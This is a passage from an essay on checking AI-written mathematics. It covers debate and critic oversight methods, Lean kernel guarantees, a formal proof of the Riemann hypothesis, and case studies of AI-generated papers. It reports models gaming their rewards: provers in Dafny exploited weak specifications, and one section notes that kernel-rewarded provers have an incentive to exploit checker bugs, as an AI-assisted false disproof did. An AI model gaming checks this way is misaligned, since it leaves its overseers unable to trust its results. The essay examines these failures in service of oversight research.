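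- The argument is stable, so that small doubts about the subclaims cause only a small doubt about the conclusion.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the verdict in a particular debate can still be wrong. An earlier version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers found and corrected the mistake and are now co-authors.

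Stability is the hardest assumption for a mathematical proof to meet. Suppose each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a claim that most studies support a drug. If two thirds of the studies support it, ρ is 4, because a quarter of those supporting studies would have to be wrong to change the majority.

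A proof has no such margin, since its conclusion follows only if every step holds. If a proof has ten steps, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and no two are ever wrong together, it fails 10% of the time, so ρ is 10. This is the least stable an argument with ten subclaims can be, because the conclusion can't change unless at least one subclaim does.

This removes most of the method's advantage. With *d* rounds, training needs roughly ρ^*d* debates to get a useful signal. Six rounds require about 4,000 debates if ρ is 4 and about a million if ρ is 10. An attacker who picked one of ten subclaims at random in each of six rounds would also need about a million debates to find a single faulty step. If the developers design the debate for a smaller ρ, it remains safe against false arguments, but an honest prover can lose with a sound proof.

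Brown-Cohen and colleagues recognise the difficulty, naming mathematical proofs as an example of arguments that depend very precisely on each subclaim. They suggest that debaters could be required to prove their mathematical subclaims in Lean. Debate might still help to judge whether a theorem is likely to be true. Worked examples, agreement with related results and a second line of argument all count as evidence, and together they may still support the theorem even if any one of them fails. But such evidence would not establish that a particular proof is valid.

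A model may also be the wrong choice of judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) studied three-round debates in which the debaters argued for opposite statements and were not allowed to concede. If the finding in its title also holds for mathematics, a weak critic would gain less from watching two strong provers argue than a person would.

### Do critics help human judges?

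A critic can also report possible errors and leave the verdict to a person. This suits mathematics because an error can be much easier to confirm than to find. Heawood needed only one map to show the flaw in a proof that had stood for eleven years. But if the critic reports no errors, the person has nothing specific to check.

In the best-known study of this arrangement, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT to find mistakes in code written by models. On naturally occurring mistakes, evaluators preferred its comments to human ones in 63% of cases. It caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, but it also invented some. Teams of a person and a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones. The person therefore mainly filtered out false alarms, which does little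 about errors the critic misses. In an earlier study, described in *FindTheFlaws* (2025), people who saw a model's criticisms of a summary noticed about 50% more flaws than people who did not.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) included mathematics questions from the Chinese university entrance exam. A small model answered 46% of them correctly, and people answering on their own did worse. Their accuracy rose to 53% when they critiqued the model's answers and to 56% when they critiqued the model's own critiques. These gains are small, and both percentages are exact multiples of 1/32, which suggests that there were few questions. If there were 64, the difference between 53% and 56% would be two answers. The experiment also used exam questions with known answers rather than proofs.

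People may find it especially hard to use a critic that is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers from an AI system they knew was usually correct. In one study, some participants also got guidance from the system on how to research its claims. The researchers conclude that it is not easy to help people judge such answers. A referee who has seen a critic correctly approve fifty papers is in a similar position when judging its verdict on the next one.

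No published experiment seems to have given research mathematicians flawed proofs to referee with and without a critic's report. Such an experiment would need to measure both how many more errors the mathematicians find when the critic reports them and how many they overlook because the critic reported none.

### Which assumptions does a mathematical proof meet?

Mathematics is in some ways ideal for these methods, because a proof divides naturally into steps and each step is either valid or not. But most of their other assumptions hold only once someone has formalized the proof.

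| Assumption | Formal proof | Informal proof |
|---|---|---|
| The argument divides into small steps | Yes | Yes, once someone supplies the missing ones |
| A fixed procedure can check each step | Yes | No |
| Training examples have reliable labels | Yes, from the kernel | Only from experts, or when the theorem is known to be false |
| The prover can justify every step it wrote | Yes, or the proof does not compile | Not if it skipped a step that it never worked out |
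| A small doubt about each step leaves only a small doubt about the conclusion | No, but the kernel checks every step | No |

A weaker critic can make the prover expand the proof until the critic can follow each step. It then needs to be strong enough to check the hardest single step, not the whole theorem. This is probably the most promising way for a critic to oversee a stronger prover, but it requires very low error rates. Suppose an expanded proof has 5,000 steps and the critic wrongly rejects one sound step in 1,000, independently each time. It will accept fewer than 1% of sound proofs of that length. To accept 95% of them, it could wrongly reject only about one sound step in 100,000. A developer could make the critic more lenient, but it would then miss more bad steps.

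Checking steps one at a time also misses errors in how they fit together, such as the one in Kempe's proof. To catch these, a critic would need everything that each step assumes about the earlier steps to be written out. Mathematicians rarely do this in informal proofs, but they have to in a proof assistant, because a step that relies on an unstated assumption does not compile.

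## What does formal checking guarantee, and where can it fail?

When a kernel accepts a formal proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. Mathematical proofs in Lean normally rest on three axioms. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, the second lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as one object, and the third picks an element from any non-empty collection. Accepting them commits a mathematician to little more than ordinary set theory does. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates set theory into the kind of logic Lean uses, and translates a version of that logic into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets.

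Lean's kernel is a program and can have bugs. Its guarantee also covers only the formal statement, which may differ from the theorem people had in mind. The claim on Lean's website that the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness" is therefore too strong.

### Four questions for a Lean proof

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, set out four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. He published them on 12 November 2026 in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the Xena blog:

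1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it rely on a kernel bug?

The first question is whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Buzzard's example is a Lean statement that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

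Someone would soon notice that mistake, because no proof of the statement would compile. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because it makes the statement easier to prove. Suppose the formaliser had required a, b and c to be positive but had accidentally also required n to be a multiple of 4. Lean would then accept a proof that covered only the case Fermat himself had proved.

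An expert can spot such mistakes in a two-line statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of the finite simple groups. The meaning of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including definitions of most of the sporadic groups, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked those lines carefully.

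Buzzard thinks the best evidence by far that Axiom's statement is right is that the code proves it. A wrong definition of a sporadic group would probably leave the real group off the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. But this evidence is weaker when a definition is too broad. If the theorem is only that every finite simple group is on the list, extra groups on the list make it easier to prove.

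Rute (2025), in *Checking large AI generated projects*, suggests testing a definition by proving small theorems that only the intended object would satisfy, as the Liquid Tensor Experiment did. An AI system can write those proofs, but a person still has to judge whether they are the right tests. Someone also has to check that the Lean code is about the paper's main theorem. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, the code is not about the main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it was.

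A very long formal proof can be difficult to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the 13 million lines in a sandbox in case the AI-written code did something harmful, and his machine ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. An outside check may therefore depend on the developer's hardware unless a university or a volunteer has a machine that large.

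Lean code that compiles may still prove something other than it appears to. Rute points out that the code can change the meaning of a symbol, and that Lean may display a statement misleadingly. To rule this out, Lean's developers launched a tool called Comparator in June 2026. Someone writes a short "challenge" file that states the theorem using only trusted definitions and leaves the proof blank. Comparator checks that the submitted code proves exactly that statement. A reader has to understand the challenge file, but can ignore the millions of lines behind the proof.

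People check whether a proof relies on a kernel bug by running it through several independently written kernels. Comparator has a "paranoid" mode for this, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

### The Riemann hypothesis

Eight days after Buzzard's post, the most famous open problem in mathematics put the four questions to the test. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum

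ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to all complex numbers except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis states that every other zero has real part 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given number can differ from its expected value.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with the company's model, Claude. It consisted of 175,187 Lean files with about 17.5 million lines of code. He released no paper with it, only a four-page note saying that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument. He said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that posting something so unreadable would be inappropriate. He later called that number a joke, and *Human Mathematicians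 Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

The outline is much easier to follow than the proof. nasqret (2026), in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, divides it into three stages:

1. Number theory supplies an upper limit on certain weighted sums over the primes up to x. The limit is only slightly larger than √x.
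2. A zero with real part greater than 1/2 would make these sums exceed the limit for some large x, so no such zero exists.
3. Apart from −2, −4 and so on, the zeros lie symmetrically about the line where the real part is 1/2. A zero to the left of the line would have a mirror image to the right, so every zero must lie on the line.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage. Alpöge adapted a method that Sergei Stepanov had used on a simpler relative of the problem. He credits Claude with a decisive and surprising suggestion, which was to chain together about √X "theta lifts" for a prime sum of length X. (A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another.)

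#### The statement

The code proves a statement that was already in Mathlib. In ordinary notation, it says that a complex number s has real part 1/2 whenever it meets three conditions:

- ζ(s) = 0, so s is a zero.
- s does not equal −2(n + 1) for any natural number n. This excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on, and it uses n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0.
- s is not 1. The zeta function has no value there, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one at 1 and the statement leaves that point out.

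*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described this formal statement sixteen months before the proof appeared. Neither Alpöge nor Claude could have shaped it to make the problem easier, and specialists had time to examine it.

#### The checks

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof and answered Buzzard's questions one by one.

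| Question | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's definition | It states the Riemann hypothesis |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it | No errors, and everyone got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared it with a file that imports only Mathlib | Exact match |
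| Does it rely on a kernel bug? | Lean's own kernel and several independent ones checked it | All accepted it |

Two of the kernels, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that neither will ever accept an invalid proof, as long as set theory is sound. This gives some protection even against a flaw in Lean's logic that every ordinary kernel would reproduce.

The kernels were also fast. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that con-leche checked the whole proof in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads, and that nanoda, another independent kernel, took 28 minutes on 80 threads. By comparison, the referees of the Kepler conjecture proof worked for about four years before they gave up.

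A few runs failed for technical reasons. Older copies of con-leche and con-ron gave no verdict on the proof because they did not support one of its constructions. Another kernel reached its default time limit on five files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo and Sutherland both ran these checks with Claude Code, an agent from the company whose model helped write the proof. Both published their logs and instructions, and other people repeated the checks, so readers don't have to rely on the agent's report of the results. If they did, its connection to the company would be a weakness.

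When the communities issued their declaration, Lean's own kernel had not finished checking the complete exported proof. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that it was still running on the morning of 22 November, though it had already accepted every file separately. This soon became unimportant because Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a shorter version of about 76,000 lines on 25 November. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six kernels accepted it the next day, after a five-hour run.

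The Riemann hypothesis is therefore proved. The same code also proves a generalised version for the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions. Mathematicians sometimes use "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for a claim about broader families, which this proof does not cover.

### When the Lean proof differs from the written one

Alpöge published no written proof, so nobody could mistake the Lean check for a check of one. Many other AI results come with both a paper and Lean code. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the code may not verify the paper, though readers may assume it does.

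Their simplest example is the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra this faulty proof:

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² ≥ 0, because both factors are non-negative.

The factorisation is wrong, as x = 0 shows, because p(0) is 1 but the product is −1. The reason given is also wrong, because x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1. The correct factorisation is

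p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1)

Here the square is never negative, and x + 1 is not negative when x ≥ −1, so the claim is true. When Bastounis and colleagues asked the model to write the faulty argument in Lean, it instead used the correct factorisation and returned a proof that compiled. Someone who saw only that the Lean version compiled might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

This happens because, in autoformalisation, the AI system usually revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it. The kernel checks only the code, so nothing in this procedure rewards staying close to the written proof. If that proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

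The same thing happened on a larger scale with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions can blow up in finite time when a suitable force acts on the fluid, and it released a paper and Lean code. One lemma in the paper concerns an equation Nφ = F on a two-dimensional torus (a square with its opposite edges joined). F is a known smooth function, N takes the derivative in a fixed direction, and the problem is to find φ and bound its size. Let ‖F‖ᵣ be the largest value that F or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. Then the two versions are:

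- Paper: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

C and K are constants that depend on m but not on F. The paper therefore needs four extra derivatives of F to control φ, and the Lean version needs five.

Both arguments split F into waves of different frequencies. To solve for φ, they divide each wave by a number that may be small, which can enlarge a wave of frequency k by a factor of about k. With four extra derivatives, the waves in F shrink at least as fast as 1/k⁴, so those in φ shrink at least as fast as 1/k³. About k waves have frequency near k, so together they contribute about k × 1/k³ = 1/k², and the sum of 1/k² over all k is finite. The Lean proof instead uses a sum whose terms shrink like 1/k⁴, which requires one more derivative.

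The paper's estimate looks sound by this calculation, and the weaker estimate was enough for the Lean proof of the final theorem. But Lean did not check the lemma as the paper states it. A mathematician applying the lemma to a function with exactly m + 4 derivatives would have to rely on the written argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found a larger difference in a bound on the effect of pressure. The Lean version includes a quantity that the paper's bound does not, and its proof takes a different route. They say the Lean proof gives no assurance that the written proof is correct, and they take no position on whether it is. The theorem is proved, but the written argument still needs refereeing like any other.

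They asked GPT-6 Astra to look for mismatches between the paper and the code, and it reported each of these two in about three minutes. They also checked both by hand, which they describe as delicate and highly time-consuming. A critic could therefore be useful for comparing a paper with its Lean code, because a kernel checks only the code.

#### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also make a much stronger claim, that faithful autoformalisation is harder than the halting problem. The halting problem is to decide, for any computer program, whether it will eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it in every case. Their argument starts from ambiguity in mathematical writing. The meaning of a sentence can depend on whether the object it mentions exists, which can be extremely hard to determine.

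For example, suppose a text says, "Let n be the number of steps that program P takes before it stops." If P never stops, there is no such n. To decide whether every such sentence makes sense, a translator would have to solve the halting problem, and more complicated definitions lead to still harder problems.

This limit applies to translators that must succeed with every possible text, including human ones if they too can only follow a computable procedure. Translating a particular paper may still be possible, just as programmers regularly prove that particular programs stop even though no method works for all of them. A translator can also leave open whether n exists, by asking the author for a proof or by adding its existence as an explicit assumption.

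We therefore can't infer much from the impossibility result about how often AI systems will mistranslate real papers. The Navier–Stokes mismatches are better evidence of a practical problem, but two examples from one long proof are not enough to estimate the error rate.

### Bugs in the kernel

In July 2026 people found two bugs that could make Lean's kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release note *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) in the Lean Language Reference, the developers fixed it in a new version on 22 July. The bug did not affect the procedure they recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

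The other bug was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted the disproof.

The disproof was invalid. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the two kernels had unrelated bugs and Kumar's proof exploited both. Nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report of their own bug. Their release note, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), warned that even Comparator had been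 vulnerable and urged people who check untrusted proofs to update nanoda too.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an unsound proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted. He compared storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it won't start when the first one breaks down.

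Two days later, de Moura reported evidence on the other side. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel for more bugs. It found several, and nanoda caught all of them. The bugs came from a deliberate search, so they don't quite meet Paulson's challenge, but they show that a second kernel can block bad proofs that the first would accept.

The protection from using several kernels depends on how independently people wrote them. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its programmers had adapted that part from the official code. Even if the kernels were written separately, their failure probabilities can't simply be multiplied as if the errors were random and independent, because someone trying to get a false proof accepted may be able to write one proof that exploits a different bug in each kernel.

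Proofs written in the ordinary way could not have triggered the Collatz bug, so it is unlikely to have spoiled honest work. It is more worrying for AI training, where a prover rewarded whenever the kernel accepts a proof has an incentive to find such bugs. The developers have added the known exploits to a public collection of tests for kernels and are helping other people write new ones. The checks of the Riemann proof used Lean 4.33.1, which came out after both repairs.

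### Weak specifications

Even a bug-free kernel can't detect when a formal statement is too weak. This problem is especially clear in software, where the formal statement specifies what a program should do. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. To rule that out, the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

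Tan trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language in which a checker proves that a program meets its specification. In the first experiment, the average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. But Tan found that the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems, so the gain overstated what they had learned. After Tan removed vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their programs, the share that passed rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two gains are not directly comparable because both the tasks and the training changed.

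The Dafny checker correctly verified that the programs met their specifications, but the specifications were wrong. This differs from a kernel bug, which can make a checker accept an invalid proof. More checkers would not have helped, since they would all have tested the same weak requirements.

In mathematics, the risk depends on who writes the formal statement and when. It was low for the Riemann hypothesis, which fits on a few lines and was in Mathlib before the proof. It is higher when one AI system writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof. It is higher still when a prover is trained on thousands of machine-written statements that nobody has read, because the prover will be rewarded for proving any that are accidentally too easy.

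### What does formalisation cost now?

Writing the formal proof used to be the part that took the most work. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. formalised the prime number theorem with an AI system, but people had to help whenever it got stuck. By March 2026 it had formalised a proof about the densest way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions without such help, according to Hales. The code was about 500,000 lines long, later pruned to about 200,000. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the eleven-day formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem took dozens of Claude agents. Anthropic counts 29,511 theorems and about 10.5 million lines in the finished proof, excluding automatically generated boilerplate.

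These projects could also draw on Mathlib, a library that over 700 contributors have built up since 2017. It contains nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions.

Checking a finished proof usually takes much less work than writing it, though a very long one still needs a large computer. The full Comparator procedure for the original Riemann proof takes about 100 gigabytes of memory. A week before Alpöge's release, a project used Lean to verify the Riemann hypothesis for all zeros up to a height of 100 million. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the project's figures of 240 million lines of code and more than 240,000 processor hours on a supercomputer. Alpöge's proof, which covers every zero, is about fourteen times shorter.

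AI has reduced the work of reading the statement less than any other part of formal checking. Tan recalls that in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a team of experts spent a month translating just the statement of the key intermediate theorem into Lean. AI systems can now draft such a translation quickly, but someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean still has to confirm that it matches the intended theorem. This may take minutes for a theorem about familiar objects, but it could take longer than refereeing an ordinary paper if the theorem depends on thousands of lines of new definitions.

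### Does a proof that nobody understands count?

Some critics of the Riemann proof do not dispute the Lean check. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something mathematicians can understand and share. A reader who follows a proof has a reason to believe the theorem that does not depend on anyone's word. De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians often trust each other in practice, but in principle any of them could check the argument alone. Millions of lines of code do not give a reader that understanding of why the theorem is true.

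A defender can answer part of this, because anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the kernels and doesn't have to take Alpöge's word, or Anthropic's. But they learn only that the theorem is true. According to The Next Web, Buzzard similarly complained that we learn nothing about mathematics from the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Correctness and understanding are separate, and a proof can provide either without the other. Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem was easy to follow but wrong, while the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct but nobody yet understands all of it. Hales values mathematics chiefly for its reliability in support of science and civilisation, and a formal proof provides that reliability whether or not anyone can read it.

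Correctness alone is already useful here, because thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis. One consequence is Robin's inequality, which says that for every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of the divisors of n is less than

e^γ · n · ln(ln n)

where γ is a constant of about 0.577. Someone had already formalised the step from the Riemann hypothesis to this inequality. Maier reports that people joined that work to the new proof and ran the result through Comparator, which accepted it. They did not need to understand theta lifts to do so.

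De Toffoli and Duede are still right that something important is missing. Mathematicians need to know how the method works if they want to extend it to other L-functions or find a simpler argument. Whether to withhold the word "proof" until they understand the method is mostly a question of terminology, since doing so would not change anyone's reasons for believing the theorem.

People have begun to work on the explanation. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, reports that volunteers cut the original code from 17.5 million lines to 13.7 million before Anthropic's team released a readable edition of about 478,000 lines. By 27 November, more than 2,000 further changes had hardly shortened it. Dehaye, who has worked on the zeta function, thinks the proof is still not elegant.

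Rubinstein has also written a 265-page draft guide in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from three AI systems. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen assumptions, none of which it yet proves in full. Lean has not checked the guide, so readers will have to look for errors as they would in any other informal proof.

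## What happened when people, critics and proof assistants checked recent mathematics?

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis attracted dozens of volunteers, some of whom had very large computers. Little of the other mathematics that appeared in 2026 got that much attention. Most of it was written in prose, some came with Lean code, and readers had to decide which parts to check.

### OpenAI's October release

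TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to some of the papers, quotes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

The first problem emerged within a day of release. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. A wrong sign is easy to miss in prose, but in Lean it would normally stop a later line from compiling.

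Five weeks later, Buzzard's post on the Xena blog still counted three withdrawals, none of them a manuscript with Lean code.

| Manuscripts | Approximate number | Withdrawn by 12 November |
|---|---|---|
| With some Lean code | 325 | 0 |
| Without Lean code | 400 | 3, all because of one error |

Nobody seems to have published a matching count of smaller corrections. The table is also weak evidence that Lean accounts for the difference in withdrawals, because all three came from one mistake, and a mistake placed at random would have landed among the manuscripts without Lean code 55% of the time.

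The manuscripts with Lean code were not a random sample either. No system can finish a formal proof of a false theorem unless the checker has a bug, so false results end up in the group without code. Suppose 4 results in 100 are false and the system formalises half of the 96 true ones. The remaining 52 include all 4 false ones, so almost 8% of them are wrong, nearly twice the rate for the whole collection. Formalisation also works best in subjects that Lean's library already covers. But Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some formalisations were complete, so the group without full code probably includes sound results whose formalisations weren't finished in time.

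Lean code in the release does not always support a paper's main claim. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4, not the full conjecture. Buzzard thinks this is already impressive, but anyone who believes the full conjecture is still relying on the written proof. Even complete code would leave the written argument unchecked, as Bastounis and colleagues showed with the Navier–Stokes paper.

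McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* downloading all the Lean proofs and finding them internally consistent, but does not claim to understand them. In mid-November, people had not yet run all of Buzzard's tests on many of the papers, though he had no reason to expect failures.

People have to check the manuscripts without Lean code. A referee usually spends eight to ten hours on a paper, so 400 manuscripts would take 3,200 to 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. These readers can't question the author the way Katz questioned Wiles, because the author is a model that outsiders can't access. So the low number of withdrawals may mean that the papers contain few errors, or that few people have read them closely.

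The share of wrong results also depends on how OpenAI chose 372 groups of results from 4,000 problems. Suppose the model solved 340 problems and wrote a flawed proof for each of the other 3,660. A filter that accepted every correct proof and 1% of the flawed ones would let through about 37 flawed proofs, and nearly one in ten published results would be wrong. Lean would catch those errors among the formalised results. The reliability of the rest depends on a selection process that outsiders cannot examine.

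### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

Google DeepMind has published the kind of figures missing for OpenAI's release. In December 2025, its researchers ran its Aletheia system on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a website listed as open. One part of Aletheia writes a proof, a second checks it in ordinary prose, and a third revises it. Feng, Trinh and colleagues describe the results in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, from January 2026.

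Aletheia's own verifier passed 212 answers. People then graded them and reached a clear verdict on 200.

| Human verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but did not answer the question Erdős meant | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, and answered the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Only five of the last 13 appeared to contain new solutions. For the other eight, somebody had already published a solution that the website had not recorded.

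The verifier need not have been especially bad to produce such a list. If Aletheia wrote one proof for each problem and the verifier accepted every correct one, it also accepted 137 of about 637 flawed proofs, or 22%. That is slightly lower than the 27% for GPT-5.5 on *AdvancedMathBench*. The list was mostly wrong because Aletheia could solve so few of the problems. Earlier sections could illustrate this effect of a low share of correct submissions only with invented proportions.

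The 50 technically correct answers are a separate kind of failure. Mathematicians often state problems loosely and expect readers to ignore trivial solutions. Someone who answers a question about Fermat's equation with 0³ + 0³ = 0³ has made no arithmetic error but has not answered the question. A critic that checks only the reasoning will accept such an answer, and so will a kernel if whoever wrote the formal statement misread the problem in the same way. Here, a person who knew what Erdős was asking caught the problem.

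### First Proof

Aletheia did much better on the First Proof challenge two months later. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians published ten problems from their own research and withheld their solutions for about a week. According to OpenAI, at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the group solved them.

Google's researchers reported that Aletheia returned proofs for six problems and no solution for the other four. Most of the experts they consulted judged each proof correct, although the experts disagreed about one. OpenAI shared attempts at all ten problems, and one of the attempts it had trusted turned out to be wrong.

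Six proofs are a small sample, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the contrast with the Erdős problems. If only 31.5% of the proofs that Aletheia accepted were still correct, it would get six correct in a row about once in a thousand tries. Google used a newer model in February, which probably helped. The problems were also different. Each First Proof problem had a proof that its authors had already found, while many of the Erdős problems may have been much too hard for the system.

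Declining to answer is valuable because it saves the experts' time. If only six of a system's ten proofs are right, submitting just those six spares the experts from refuting four flawed ones, but someone still has to confirm that all six are right. On First Proof, the graders could compare each attempt with a known solution, which nobody could have done for most of OpenAI's October results.

### An expert, AI readers and Lean on one draft

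On 20 November, after Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that claims to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. 财联社, a Chinese news agency, reports in *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026) that Masullo had worked on it for about twelve years, beginning as a doctoral student of Brian Conrad. He used no AI. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) wrote that Conrad had been reading the draft closely for months and that it was "so far looking good". The original plan was to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year, polish the text and show it to more experts before announcing it.

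About eight hours later, Vakil added a note, quoted by Torres, that several people had reported problems in the proof that they had found with the help of different AI models. According to a summary by the mathematician John Baez, reported by 财联社, a key calculation might be wrong and one inference did not hold. The part meant to give the final result contained only placeholder text, with no statement or proof of the central theorem.

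Masullo replied that the draft was not fit to submit or circulate, and that he had known it contained many errors. Conrad told reporters that a major revision was under way.

The comparison with Conrad shows how quickly AI critics can examine a very long proof. The models found these problems in eight hours, whereas a referee who spent ten minutes on each of the 940 pages would need about 157 hours. The comparison doesn't show that the models found what an expert had missed for months. Conrad was helping an author improve a draft and may already have known about some of the problems, and placeholder text is easy to notice without an AI model.

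The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage received several of these AI analyses and did not take them seriously at first sight because, as Persiflage (2026) explains in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, ChatGPT often makes serious objections to errors that are easy to fix. Persiflage doubted the proof anyway, for other reasons, and criticised Vakil for posting it, since as president of the American Mathematical Society he seemed to be lending it his authority. Neither the AI reports nor the reputations of the people involved had settled whether the proof was correct.

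A public project then tried to settle it in Lean. McBurnett reports that by 30 November about ninety people and their coding agents had formalised the draft. They found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the argument depends on a single step logically equivalent to what Masullo set out to prove.

The equivalent step matters much more than the number 293. Some of the false statements may only lack a condition the author intended, such as a requirement that a number be positive. But if a proof of a hypothesis relies on an unproved statement equivalent to that hypothesis, the proof is circular. The draft would then fail as a proof even if Masullo corrected every other line. Alpöge's proof does not make the draft's argument valid, just as the truth of the four-colour theorem did not make Kempe's argument valid.

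The project also used Lean to confirm criticisms, although people normally use proof assistants to confirm theorems. When a critic reports that a lemma is false, someone can write a formal counterexample and have Lean's kernel check it, so the author and readers no longer have to trust the critic. The formal statement must still match the original lemma, because a counterexample to a mistranslated lemma doesn't show that the original is false.

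Using Lean to refute bad steps works less well when the conclusion of the step is true. Suppose an author writes that if n is even, then n + 2 is even "because every number is even". Lean can refute that reason, but if the author had written only "clearly", there would be nothing false to refute. A person or a critic would still have to decide whether the gap was acceptable.

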